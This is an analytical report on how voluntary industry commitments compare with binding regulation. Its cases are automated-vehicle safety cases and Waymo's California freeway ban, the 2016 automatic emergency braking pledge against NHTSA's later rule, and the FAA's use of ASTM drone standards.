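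The comments suggest that companies will join a voluntary scheme if it requires little of them, as the self-assessments did, but may stay out if it exposes their cars to real scrutiny. The comments aren't proof, because a trade association that dislikes a programme has an incentive to predict low participation. The change of president probably mattered too. The Biden administration proposed AV STEP in its last days, and the Trump administration never advanced it and announced its own framework in April 2025.

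Congress has considered bills on automated vehicles for years without passing a general safety law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May 2026, would create federal safety requirements for automated trucks and allow a federal agency to override some state rules. Most of the industry supported the truck bill even though it would require companies to report incidents. Companies may accept some extra duties in return for a single federal rule if they would otherwise have to satisfy dozens of states.

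### How a safety case works

The hardest problem for any of these regulators is deciding what counts as safe enough. They could count crashes, but that takes a great deal of driving. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash every 100 million miles. If an automated car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive n miles without a fatal crash would be about e^(−n/100,000,000). That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 million miles, so a company's car would have to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than a human driver.

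A driverless car's safety record might not apply to the next version of its software. The Congressional Research Service notes that frequent updates make a record of past miles less reliable, and that driverless taxis run only in limited areas, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary drivers. A car could also pass every test on a test track and still fail in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

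*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The developer makes claims about the vehicle, explains why each claim should be true and provides evidence for it.

For example, a developer might claim that its car will not drive into a closed lane on a freeway. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 15 metres. The developer could argue that the car always recognises a row of cones from at least 105 metres away, and support this with thousands of simulated closures, test-track trials and records from test cars on real roads. A reviewer would look for gaps, such as simulations that leave out heavy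 rain, knocked-over cones or closures that began only a few minutes earlier. If one of the developer's cars later drove into a closed lane, the company would have to fix the car, restrict where it drives or make a more limited claim.

This method suits a new technology because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance how every car will work. But its value depends on who reads the argument and what happens if it is weak. If a company writes its own safety case and nobody can reject it, the document is a more detailed version of the voluntary self-assessment.

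### The UN makes the safety case a requirement

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation that each country must put into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Both rely heavily on the safety case, together with an audited safety management system and continued monitoring once the cars are in use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

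The technical regulation requires a car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, install equipment that records safety data, and keep reporting on the car's performance. In the version that carmakers saw before the vote, the safety case needed an independent review, and authorities would assess it before the car went on sale.

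Neither text had by itself made a safety case compulsory by the start of December 2026. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published before the vote, countries that accept the technical regulation should begin the process of adopting all or part of it, but a country that decides it can't need only explain why in writing. In the United States, NHTSA would have to write a domestic rule, and there is no guarantee of how much of the UN text it would keep. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that China's own regulation was based on the global draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

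The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The regulation matters most in places that already require official approval for vehicles. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for the government to authorise self-driving vehicles.

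Industry texts supplied part of what the UN requires. Carmakers and standards organisations took part in the drafting, which lasted about five years. The alliance found that the rules on safety management overlap substantially with four existing ISO standards, which cover functional safety, hazards that arise when nothing has broken, cybersecurity and risk management. It asked NHTSA to accept those standards as a means of compliance with the matching UN requirements. The alliance therefore had a reason to emphasise the overlap, but its comparison is specific enough to be credible.

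Carmakers supported safety cases and urged the United States to vote for the regulation, but they opposed the parts that would constrain them most. They objected to official approval before sale, which NHTSA has no legal power to require, and preferred that the agency check documents and audit companies. They wanted companies to be allowed to use their own staff as independent reviewers. They also argued that "competent and careful" has no measurable definition and that a rule against ever causing a collision is impossible to meet.

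Some of these objections are fair. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and two engineers could easily disagree about how a careful driver would handle a wet junction. But the alliance's alternative, the absence of "unreasonable risk", is hardly easier to measure, and it would leave more of the judgement to the manufacturer.

### The argument over who should write the rules

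The main argument for letting industry lead is that the companies building these cars know most about how they fail, and their designs differ. NHTSA's 2017 guidance let each developer choose its own methods because the technology was changing quickly and no single standard existed for judging it. A premature rule could require the wrong test for years. The alliance also warned that heavy documentation can slow software updates, including ones that make a car safer. It doubted that any government yet has the expertise to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the UN text calls for.

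If automated cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that kept them off the road for several years could also lead to more injuries than it prevented. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. In an early review of roughly 7 million driverless miles, Waymo found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than among comparable human drivers.

Safety advocates mostly accept that automated cars could save lives, but several groups want more testing and stricter evaluation first. One worry is that some systems are worse at detecting pedestrians in certain situations. They also objected that AV STEP, as a voluntary programme, could not cover the whole industry, because a careless company could decline to join and still run its cars on public roads.

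The advocates have the better argument about coverage, but the industry is more convincing when it says that regulators could not have written a good driving test in 2017. A compulsory safety case partly answers both concerns, because every company has to argue that its car is safe but can choose how to make that argument. It does not settle whether a company should need an official to accept the argument before the car carries passengers.

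### California takes Waymo off the freeways

California already controls driverless cars in another way, through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, meaning service to the public. Federal regulators are responsible for how vehicles are built, while states license drivers and regulate traffic. Permits let a state apply some of its traditional control over drivers to companies that operate driverless cars.

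On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state also cited an incident on Interstate 280, in which a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV added restrictions to both of Waymo's permits, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

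The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything on Route 101, and that it was working with the state to resume service. The restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

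California restricted Waymo's permit within six days of the incident on Route 101, without having to write a new rule, prove that Waymo had broken an industry standard or wait for someone to be injured. By then, NHTSA's framework for judging how automated cars drive had been pending for almost six years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NHTSA, because restricting one company's permit is much easier than writing a national rule. California also acted only after cars had entered construction zones more than once, and a permit does not guarantee that anyone will find such a fault beforehand.

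In response to the order, Waymo paused its freeway service in every market, including those outside California, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it paused the service to evaluate its performance. It may also have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere, or have decided that a fault in California was likely to appear in Texas. Safety problems had also led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

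Waymo had belonged to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium for almost four years by then, and the consortium's 2023 best practice called for continuous monitoring and prompt fixes. The incidents don't prove that Waymo ignored the best practice, because it may have followed the recommended process, found the fault and failed to fix it. The permit gave the DMV the power to take the cars off the freeway when a fault went unfixed, which the best practice did not give the consortium.

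## Did carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking delay a rule or prepare one?

There are too few driverless cars to measure much of what their safety documents changed. Automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature in ordinary cars, has a fuller record. Sensors such as radar or cameras detect an imminent crash and warn the driver, and the car brakes by itself if the driver doesn't react in time. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market pledged to make the feature standard. Public records show who signed, what each company then built and what law followed.

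NHTSA brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Ten companies had agreed to the idea in September 2015. The deadline was 1 September 2022 for vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds and three years later for those of up to 10,000 pounds (IIHS 2016). The companies promised automatic braking on "virtually all" vehicles, which meant 95%. The target applied to the production year that began on the deadline, so they had until August 2023 to meet it for the lighter vehicles.

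### What the pledge and the later rule ask of a car

The pledge relied on two track tests that the institute already ran, at 12 and 25 mph. A car passed if it took at least 10 mph off its speed in either test, or 5 mph in both. A system could therefore pass by slowing a car from 12 mph to 2 mph, even if it did nothing at 25 mph. It could also pass by slowing a car from 25 mph to 15 mph before it hit the car in front. That reduction is still useful because the energy of a crash is proportional to the square of the speed, so a crash at 15 mph has 64% less energy than one at 25 mph.

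NHTSA's rule of May 2024, known as FMVSS 127, is far more demanding. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe its main requirements:

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Lose 10 mph in one low-speed test, or 5 mph in both | Avoid the collision at up to 62 mph |
| Top speed at which the brakes must engage | 25 mph, the faster of the two tests | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
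| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
| Enforcement | Companies attest to their own results | NHTSA can test cars and require recalls |

With equally hard braking, a car needs about six times as much road to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph, so its sensors must recognise an obstacle much earlier. Most pedestrian systems also worked poorly at night, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

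### Who complied, and when

*Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) gives the share of new vehicles with automatic braking. It was published by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, and covers nine companies with about 80% of the market. The compliance dates come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose reporting years end on 31 August.

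| Year | Automatic braking | Pedestrian braking | Companies that first met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 1.4% | |
| 2016 | 8.7% | 5.8% | |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 19.0% | |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 30.2% | Mercedes-Benz, Tesla |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 48.8% | Audi, Volvo |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 63.9% | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen |
| 2021 | 80.0% | 73.4% | Ford, Honda |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 81.2% | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis |
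| 2023 (to July) | 94.0% | 91.9% | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche |

All twenty signatories met the target for lighter vehicles. Buyers of expensive cars mostly benefited first, as the Consumer Federation of America complained in *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine* (2017). In 2017 Mercedes-Benz fitted automatic braking to 96% of its cars and Ford to 2%. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, was still at 14% in 2020.

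It is hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused. PARTS calls it "instrumental", but NHTSA and several signatories belong to PARTS. The best evidence is what the slowest companies did at the deadline. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each had automatic braking on between 70% and 75% of their vehicles in 2022, and on between 96% and 99% a year later. No law set that deadline, and the rule NHTSA had by then proposed would have given them another four years. The pledge is the most likely reason that all four finished at the same time.

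It's less clear that the pledge explains the years before that. Pedestrian braking, which the pledge left out, spread almost as fast. So did lane-keeping assistance, from 1.4% to 86.3%, and automatic high beams, from 7.5% to 89.8%. These features can share a forward-facing camera with automatic braking, so the pledge may have helped them spread. Blind-spot warning, which needs sensors facing elsewhere, rose more slowly, from 25.1% to 73.3%. But safety ratings and falling costs could have produced much the same pattern, and the figures can't separate their effects from the pledge's.

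The pledge's later target applied to a carmaker's whole output, so a company could meet it while leaving most of its big pickups without automatic braking. General Motors had already passed 95% on this measure in 2023, with the technology on only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds.

Automatic braking systems reduce crashes. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that analyses the PARTS partnership's data, found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles that had them. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which drew on 21.2 million crashes, also found that the systems had improved over time.

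### The petition that NHTSA turned down

Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule on 13 January 2016, two months before the agency announced the full pledge. They had reason to expect one, because NHTSA had granted a similar petition for heavy trucks in October 2015. The agency had 120 days to answer the January petition and missed the deadline.

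In a letter that May, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its fellow petitioners attacked the pledge. They objected that a company could abandon it without telling anyone, that a car that failed the tests would not have to be recalled, and that buyers could not learn from the window sticker whether the automatic brakes could stop the car from 40 mph or just barely from 12. Some Hondas on sale that year could already stop from 40. The petitioners predicted that such a low target would "freeze" the technology for a decade, but later crash data show that they were wrong.

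The petitioners also accused NHTSA of negotiating behind closed doors to avoid a rule. The dates don't fit that charge very well, since half the signatories had committed four months before the petition. NHTSA also published minutes of its meetings with the industry, which record a separate meeting in January 2016 that included two of the three petitioners. Carmakers may still have hoped to prevent a rule they expected, which is how the pre-emption model would explain the pledge.

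Consumer Watchdog and its allies went to court over the unanswered petition. NHTSA denied it on 18 January 2017, relying heavily on the pledge (Federal Register, 2017). It expected the pledge and safety ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, up to three years sooner or possibly more. It saw no market failure to correct, considered other rules more urgent, and could return to the subject if the companies fell short.

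The three-year figure was NHTSA's own estimate. The insurers' institute estimated that having the brakes three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. It later raised its forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025.

NHTSA refused to start a rule and gave a voluntary commitment as one of its reasons, which is unusually direct evidence of displacement. The other half of its plan, the ratings programme, moved slowly. NHTSA proposed a pedestrian braking rating in December 2015 but did not finalise an update that included one until late 2024. It then delayed the update until the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that test procedures were missing, as Shepardson (2025) reported.

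### Congress orders a rule

Congress took the decision away from NHTSA in November 2021, when the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act required the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology. Similar language had appeared in bills in 2020 and earlier in 2021. Twelve of the twenty companies had met their pledge by then, so Congress was requiring equipment that most new cars already had.

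NHTSA's 2023 proposal would have required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph. The final rule raised the speed to 62 mph and gave most companies until September 2029 to comply. By NHTSA's estimate, the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, represents many of the companies that had signed the pledge. It asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Its president called the agency's refusal to make major changes "disastrous" and said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The Trump administration took office three days later and soon had the case put on hold. It was still on hold in April 2026.

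Some of the pledge's supporters backed the rule. Consumer Reports, which had helped to monitor the pledge, welcomed the proposed rule, and the insurers' institute had petitioned for the requirement covering pedestrians in the dark. In 2024, American Family Insurance, whose chief executive chaired the institute's board in 2016, joined the American Public Health Association and others in a letter urging NHTSA to reject the industry's petition.

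On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give most carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its 2024 automatic braking rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on how often the systems brake when they shouldn't. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because the rule already gave companies more than five years.

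If the estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their automatic braking anyway. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalises the delay. Either way, as of December 2026, carmakers can still legally sell new cars in the United States without automatic braking.

### What would have happened without the pledge?

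Supporters of the pledge assume that a rule could not have taken effect before 2025. If so, carmakers fitted a modest system to nearly every car about two years before a rule could have required it. Critics assume that NHTSA could have finished a rule in three or four years, as the transportation secretary had recently estimated for rulemaking in general, and that the rule would have required much more than the pledge did.

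NHTSA's record suggests the critics' timetable was optimistic. Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). A closer comparison is heavy trucks, for which NHTSA granted a petition to work on a braking rule in October 2015. There was no pledge to delay that rule, yet the agency didn't propose it until June 2023, a month after it proposed the rule for cars. Trucks present different engineering problems, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that granting a petition did not guarantee a quick rule.

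The actual rule for cars has a 2029 deadline, seven years and ten months after Congress ordered it. If NHTSA had granted the petition in January 2016 and moved at that speed, carmakers would have had to comply by November 2023, about three months after they completed the pledge. That rule would have been weaker than the 2024 one, since cars still struggle to meet the 2024 requirements, but it might reasonably have required cars to stop from about 40 mph, as some Hondas already could. The pledge therefore may not have put the brakes in cars much sooner than a rule would have, and NHTSA's decision to rely on it probably delayed a stricter, enforceable minimum by several years. That delay would have mattered most to people whose cars had the weakest systems.

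Automatic braking might have spread without either the pledge or a rule. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, traces how NHTSA, which Congress created in 1966 to force new safety technology on carmakers, lost badly in court and turned to recalls. The agency came to rely more on voluntary agreements, and when it returned to making rules, it mostly required equipment that companies were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that much of this equipment would have become nearly universal anyway. If that is true of automatic braking, the pledge deserves less credit than its supporters give it, and a rule would also have added little unless it required more than companies planned to build.

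Mashaw and Harfst also explain why NHTSA avoided such rules. Carmakers had little reason to fight a requirement they already met, so the agency escaped lawsuits and political trouble, though Mashaw and Harfst think its deference may have led to deaths during the long dispute over airbags. The braking rule fits their account well, since the industry accepted a test at 12 mph but went to court over one at 62 mph.

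NHTSA could have pursued a rule while the pledge was running. The pledge helped spread equipment that already worked, and companies could have kept fitting it while the agency developed tests for pedestrians and higher speeds. In its 2017 denial, the agency promised to monitor progress and consider a rule if necessary. By 2020 ten companies had met the target and five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Consumer Reports was already calling for all new cars to have pedestrian detection and highway-speed braking by 2025. NHTSA did not propose a rule until 2023, eighteen months after Congress ordered one.

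## Why did regulators use some drone standards and ignore others?

American drone companies needed a federal rule before they could operate freely, whereas carmakers could sell cars with or without automatic brakes. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), flying a small drone for business was "effectively prohibited" without the agency's special permission. The aircraft needed an airworthiness certificate, and a standard one took three to five years to get, by which time the drone would be out of date. Pilots who flew for pay generally needed a commercial licence, which required 250 hours of flying but no training in what to do if a drone's radio link failed. They also had to watch for and avoid other aircraft, which the FAA interpreted as requiring someone on board.

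In the mid-2000s ASTM International set up a committee on drones, F38, and the FAA began work on a rule for small drones. Drone companies had good reason to help write the rule. The FAA later accepted an F38 standard on identifying drones in flight, but it did not use an earlier set of F38 standards, though it had requested both.

### What the FAA did with standards for small aeroplanes

ASTM also wrote standards for small aeroplanes, so the FAA's treatment of them is a useful comparison. The agency takes part in ASTM's revisions, checks each published standard against its own rule, and announces which ones it accepts as a means of compliance (one way, but not the only way, to meet the rule). Of the 63 means it accepted in 2018, 46 were ASTM's text unchanged and 17 included changes by the FAA.

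Some of those changes were minor, such as adding missing entries to a list of related standards. In the technical changes, the Federal Aviation Administration substituted its own text on how much lift a designer must assume on each wing when checking its strength, and on how long a turbine engine must idle on the ground in icing conditions. The accepted standards also did not cover a powered trim system that starts moving by itself, which can push an aeroplane's nose up or down. A company whose aeroplane had powered trim needed an additional method, such as following an older federal requirement.

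The aeroplane committee had a big advantage over F38 because federal airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes already existed, and in most areas the FAA wanted the new standards to keep aeroplanes as safe as the old rules had. Both sides therefore knew roughly what an adequate standard would contain. The arrangement was still in use in May 2025, when the FAA (2025) announced that it had reviewed a newer edition of the main ASTM standard against 65 sections of its rule, and it again accepted some parts without changes.

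### Seven standards for a rule that changed

Drones had no such history. In April 2008 the FAA set up an advisory committee on rules for small drones, with ASTM's F38 committee as a voting member. The advisory committee delivered its recommendations a year later. In August 2009 the FAA asked standards bodies whether they could write the technical standards that a rule would need. F38 was one of only two groups it approved, according to ASTM International. *AviationPros* reported the choice in February 2010 in *ASTM Committee to Aid Federal Aviation Administration by Developing Standards*.

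The FAA had already used ASTM standards to help it admit light sport aircraft, a class of small recreational aeroplanes, and it was considering a similar arrangement for drones. Operators would have to comply with both federal rules and industry standards before they could fly for pay. In February 2010, FAA representatives met the F38 committee and told it which standards they wanted first. F38 planned to produce 14 new standards by that October and hoped that companies would be flying drones routinely within two years.

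The work took much longer, and ASTM announced seven standards for small drones in 2014. ASTM International's *Operations Standards for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* lists their subjects: design and construction, batteries, the radio link between pilot and drone, quality assurance in the factory, checks on finished aircraft, maintenance, and the flight manual. The standards covered much of what the FAA regulates in crewed aircraft, from design to maintenance.

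By then the FAA had decided to start with a rule for the least risky drone flights. From 2005 until November 2013 it had tried to write a single rule for as many kinds of small drone flight as possible, with stricter requirements for riskier ones. That rule was delayed because a pilot on the ground can't see other aircraft as a pilot on board can, and because a drone that loses its radio link can fly out of control. The law also required every drone to have an airworthiness certificate until February 2012, when Congress let the transportation secretary waive the certificate for drones that posed little risk.

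F38 had therefore written standards for a rule that the FAA was no longer trying to make. Publishing them did not solve the FAA's certification problem either. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (June 2014) reported that the FAA had no design standards for civilian drones and so could not certify new ones. ASTM had published a design standard by then, but the FAA had not accepted it. The auditors counted only 20 active airworthiness certificates for private drones, 18 of them experimental. They also found that the FAA had worked with another standards body, RTCA, for more than nine years without reaching agreement on how drones should perform.

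### Why the 2016 rule didn't need them

The FAA issued its small-drone rule, Part 107, in June 2016. It covers non-recreational drones under 55 pounds and does not require an airworthiness certificate. Pilots must pass a knowledge test or already hold another type of pilot certificate. They have to inspect the drone before flying, keep it in sight, and generally stay below 400 feet and under 100 mph. They may not fly over bystanders in the open without a waiver, and they need permission from air traffic control near airports.

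These limits take the place of a design standard. A drone close to the maximum weight and speed has about 25 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 13 mph, and could easily kill someone. Part 107 is meant to ensure that nobody is underneath if the drone falls, rather than to make a fall less likely, as a design standard would.

FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains that the agency considered using consensus standards to judge airworthiness but decided against it because they were "still under development" and so could not be the "sole mandatory means of compliance". This isn't a very good reason, because ASTM had published the seven standards two years earlier, though others were unfinished. The FAA also doesn't normally make a standard the only way to comply. It could have accepted the finished ones as an option, as it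 later did for small aeroplanes.

The agency's cost argument was stronger. It concluded that if pilots kept their drones in sight and away from bystanders, certification "would not provide sufficient additional mitigation to justify the costs". It also wanted to let pilots reduce risk in ways that didn't depend on technology. On this view, even complete and excellent design standards would have been unnecessary, because Part 107 had no design requirement for them to satisfy.

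More than 40 commenters supported the decision not to require certificates, many arguing that certification was slow and would hold back new designs. Kansas State University's drone programme suggested, as a compromise, that manufacturers or operators certify their own drones against consensus standards. Air Tractor, which makes crop-spraying aeroplanes, thought the FAA knew little about the quality of the control systems in off-the-shelf drones and said that somebody should at least test, inspect and certify them.

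Air Tractor had a point, because an operating limit protects people only if pilots obey it. Many drone users were already ignoring the rules. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gave the FAA's count of 97 reported incidents in February and March 2015, up from three in the same months of 2014. The FAA thought greater awareness explained some of the increase. The incident reports are better evidence of careless flying than of bad design, though, since a drone that met all seven ASTM standards could still be flown in front of an airliner.

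### The price of reading a standard

People also complained about having to pay to read the seven standards. sUAS News' *ASTM adopt new standards* put the price of the full set at $279. ASTM's president, James Thomas, replied in a letter included in the article that the organisation received no government money for writing standards. He argued that charging readers kept the cost of taking part low, and that more than half of the participants came from small and medium-sized companies. ASTM also let anyone read a standard free while an agency was proposing to incorporate it into a regulation, and it kept more than 1,000 incorporated standards free online.

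In Airscope's *Taint It A Shame ASTM*, a repost of a 2018 column, a former F38 participant recalls leaving the committee over the idea that people would have to pay to see part of a federal regulation. The writer also objects that Google, Amazon and Intel had sponsored the committee's meetings. Sponsorship doesn't prove that those companies controlled the votes, but small firms had reason to worry, since they could less easily afford to send staff to years of meetings.

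Thomas's answer fits incorporation by reference better than it fits means of compliance. The FAA can accept a standard without writing it into the regulation, and ASTM may then keep charging for it. For a manufacturer, the price is trivial compared with the cost of building a drone that meets the standard. The price matters more to people who want to check what the FAA has accepted, such as a local official or a resident under a delivery route.

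According to the 2018 column, the FAA had not adopted any of F38's published standards in more than 13 years. That is no longer true, but ASTM has withdrawn much of the committee's early work. ASTM International's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness* lists ten drone standards, with editions from 2006 to 2008, that were withdrawn between 2014 and 2017. They covered subjects such as engines, maintenance manuals and avoiding other aircraft. In 2014 the committee also moved to withdraw a practical test for drone pilots, because the FAA and most other aviation authorities were keeping pilot testing for themselves.

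The same subcommittee handled five of the seven 2014 standards. In 2023 it withdrew two of them, on quality assurance and checks on finished aircraft. That doesn't necessarily mean ASTM has abandoned those subjects, and it now has a newer standard on approving drone production. The other three, on design, the radio link and batteries, have editions from 2022, but a standard can stay in print for years without any regulator relying on it.

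### Flights over people and deliveries

The FAA had more use for technical standards once it began to allow riskier flights. Part 107 originally required a waiver to fly over bystanders. By late 2021 the agency had created categories of small drone that could fly over them without one if they met safety requirements. FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Operations Over Human Beings* (2021) announced a method of showing compliance for two of these categories. F38 has its own test for how dangerous a drone would be if it hit someone.

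The FAA can accept a method that a company developed without a standards committee. A September 2025 FAA notice covers a method that the company AVSS wrote for flights over people. This route avoids years of committee meetings, but the company must return to the FAA for approval whenever it changes the text.

Some drones, including those that deliver packages, still go through certification. At the FAA's request, F38 wrote a standard for demonstrating a low-risk drone's reliability by flying it for many hours without an incident. Hunt reports in *Standards Up in the Air* that drones meant for cities have to fly more hours than those meant for the countryside. As with driverless cars, demonstrating a lower failure rate requires a longer record without failures.

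### Remote identification

F38 had its clearest success with remote identification, a way to find out whose drone is overhead. The committee published its standard, F3411, in 2019. ASTM International compared it to a car's licence plate because the public can see a drone's assigned ID but not its operator's personal details. The drone also transmits its location, speed and direction, either by broadcasting a signal that a nearby phone can pick up or over the internet to a service company.

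The broadcast and network methods have different weaknesses. Suppose a police officer sees a drone over a stadium. If the drone broadcasts, the officer's phone can pick up the signal directly, even without mobile coverage, but a colleague across town may be out of range. If the drone uses the network method, the colleague can look it up online, but only if the drone has an internet connection. F3411 supported both methods. Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, welcomed that choice.

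Phil Kenul, F38's chair, said remote identification was the FAA's highest priority, and that the committee published F3411 before the federal rule because the agency asked it to. The rule followed in January 2021 and requires drones, with a few exceptions, to broadcast their identification. Manufacturers can build the equipment in or sell it as a separate module. ASTM then began revising F3411 and wrote F3586, which explains how to comply with the rule.

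ASTM submitted F3586 on 13 May 2022, and the FAA accepted it 90 days later. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) kept the whole text but added three requirements, because the agency thought the standard did too little to prevent tampering. Under F3586, manufacturers had to hide certain items from users, but a user might still install altered software or disconnect the transmitter. The FAA therefore required manufacturers to protect the broadcast from anyone who might alter or disable it, to make the equipment and its software harder to modify, and to decide whether hiding the items is enough and add further protection if it isn't.

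When the FAA accepted F3586, it gave the standard legal standing and added requirements that made it stricter. The agency did less for F3411's network method because the rule requires the message to be broadcast. A manufacturer that uses F3586 must declare to the FAA that its product meets the standard and the agency's additions. The declaration is evidence of how the company built the drone, but not of whether the owner flies it with the broadcast working, which is what matters to a police officer at a stadium.

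The FAA had asked for both the 2014 standards and F3411, so a request from the regulator was not enough to get a standard used. The remote identification rule required particular equipment, and manufacturers of drones for use in American airspace had to show that their drones complied. Part 107 did not create a similar need for a design standard. F38 also wrote F3586 after the remote identification rule was final and could check each requirement against its text, whereas it had planned the 2014 standards around a rule that had not yet been written.

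Remote identification also needs a common standard, as fire hose fittings do, because a phone has to be able to read the signals from every manufacturer's drones. The 2014 standards on subjects such as batteries did not have the advantage of being needed for compatibility.

### Europe and drone traffic

Some European countries wrote basic drone rules before the United States did. In July 2015, when the FAA was still approving flights case by case, GAO found that France and Britain had well-established regulations. France was also approving some flights beyond the pilot's sight. Like the United States, these countries still lacked good equipment for detecting other aircraft. Their experience suggests that a regulator can permit simple flights before engineers have finished the standards for harder ones, as the FAA did a year later.

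ASTM has tried to write standards that work in both North America and Europe. It revised F3411 to fit both regions' rules and signed an agreement with the standards body ASD-STAN to cooperate on direct remote identification in Europe. The Swiss aviation authority, the FAA and NASA also contributed to an ASTM F38 standard for drone traffic management. The standard is meant to help companies that provide traffic services to drones work together, and it covers issues such as which flights get priority.

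Drone traffic services need a common standard for much the same reason as remote identification. If two companies manage drones over the same city, each needs to know where the other's drones will be. The Swiss authority helped write the standard, which was a sign of official interest. But F38 had also worked closely with the FAA before 2014, so a regulator that helps draft a standard won't necessarily use it.

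### What the FAA left to voluntary practice

The FAA left some concerns about drones out of its rules, including privacy, which its 2015 proposal described as beyond the scope of the rulemaking. The agency promised to take part in talks on privacy, transparency and accountability led by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. A presidential memorandum had called for this approach eight days before the proposal appeared. The FAA also noted that state law might help people whose privacy a drone had invaded.

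The FAA pointed to a voluntary process where it might have written a privacy rule. This is weak evidence that the process displaced a rule, because the agency's stated reason was the limited scope of its rulemaking. It did not claim that voluntary practices would protect privacy as well as a rule. NHTSA had come much closer to claiming that a voluntary approach would work as well as a rule when it rejected the petition on automatic braking.

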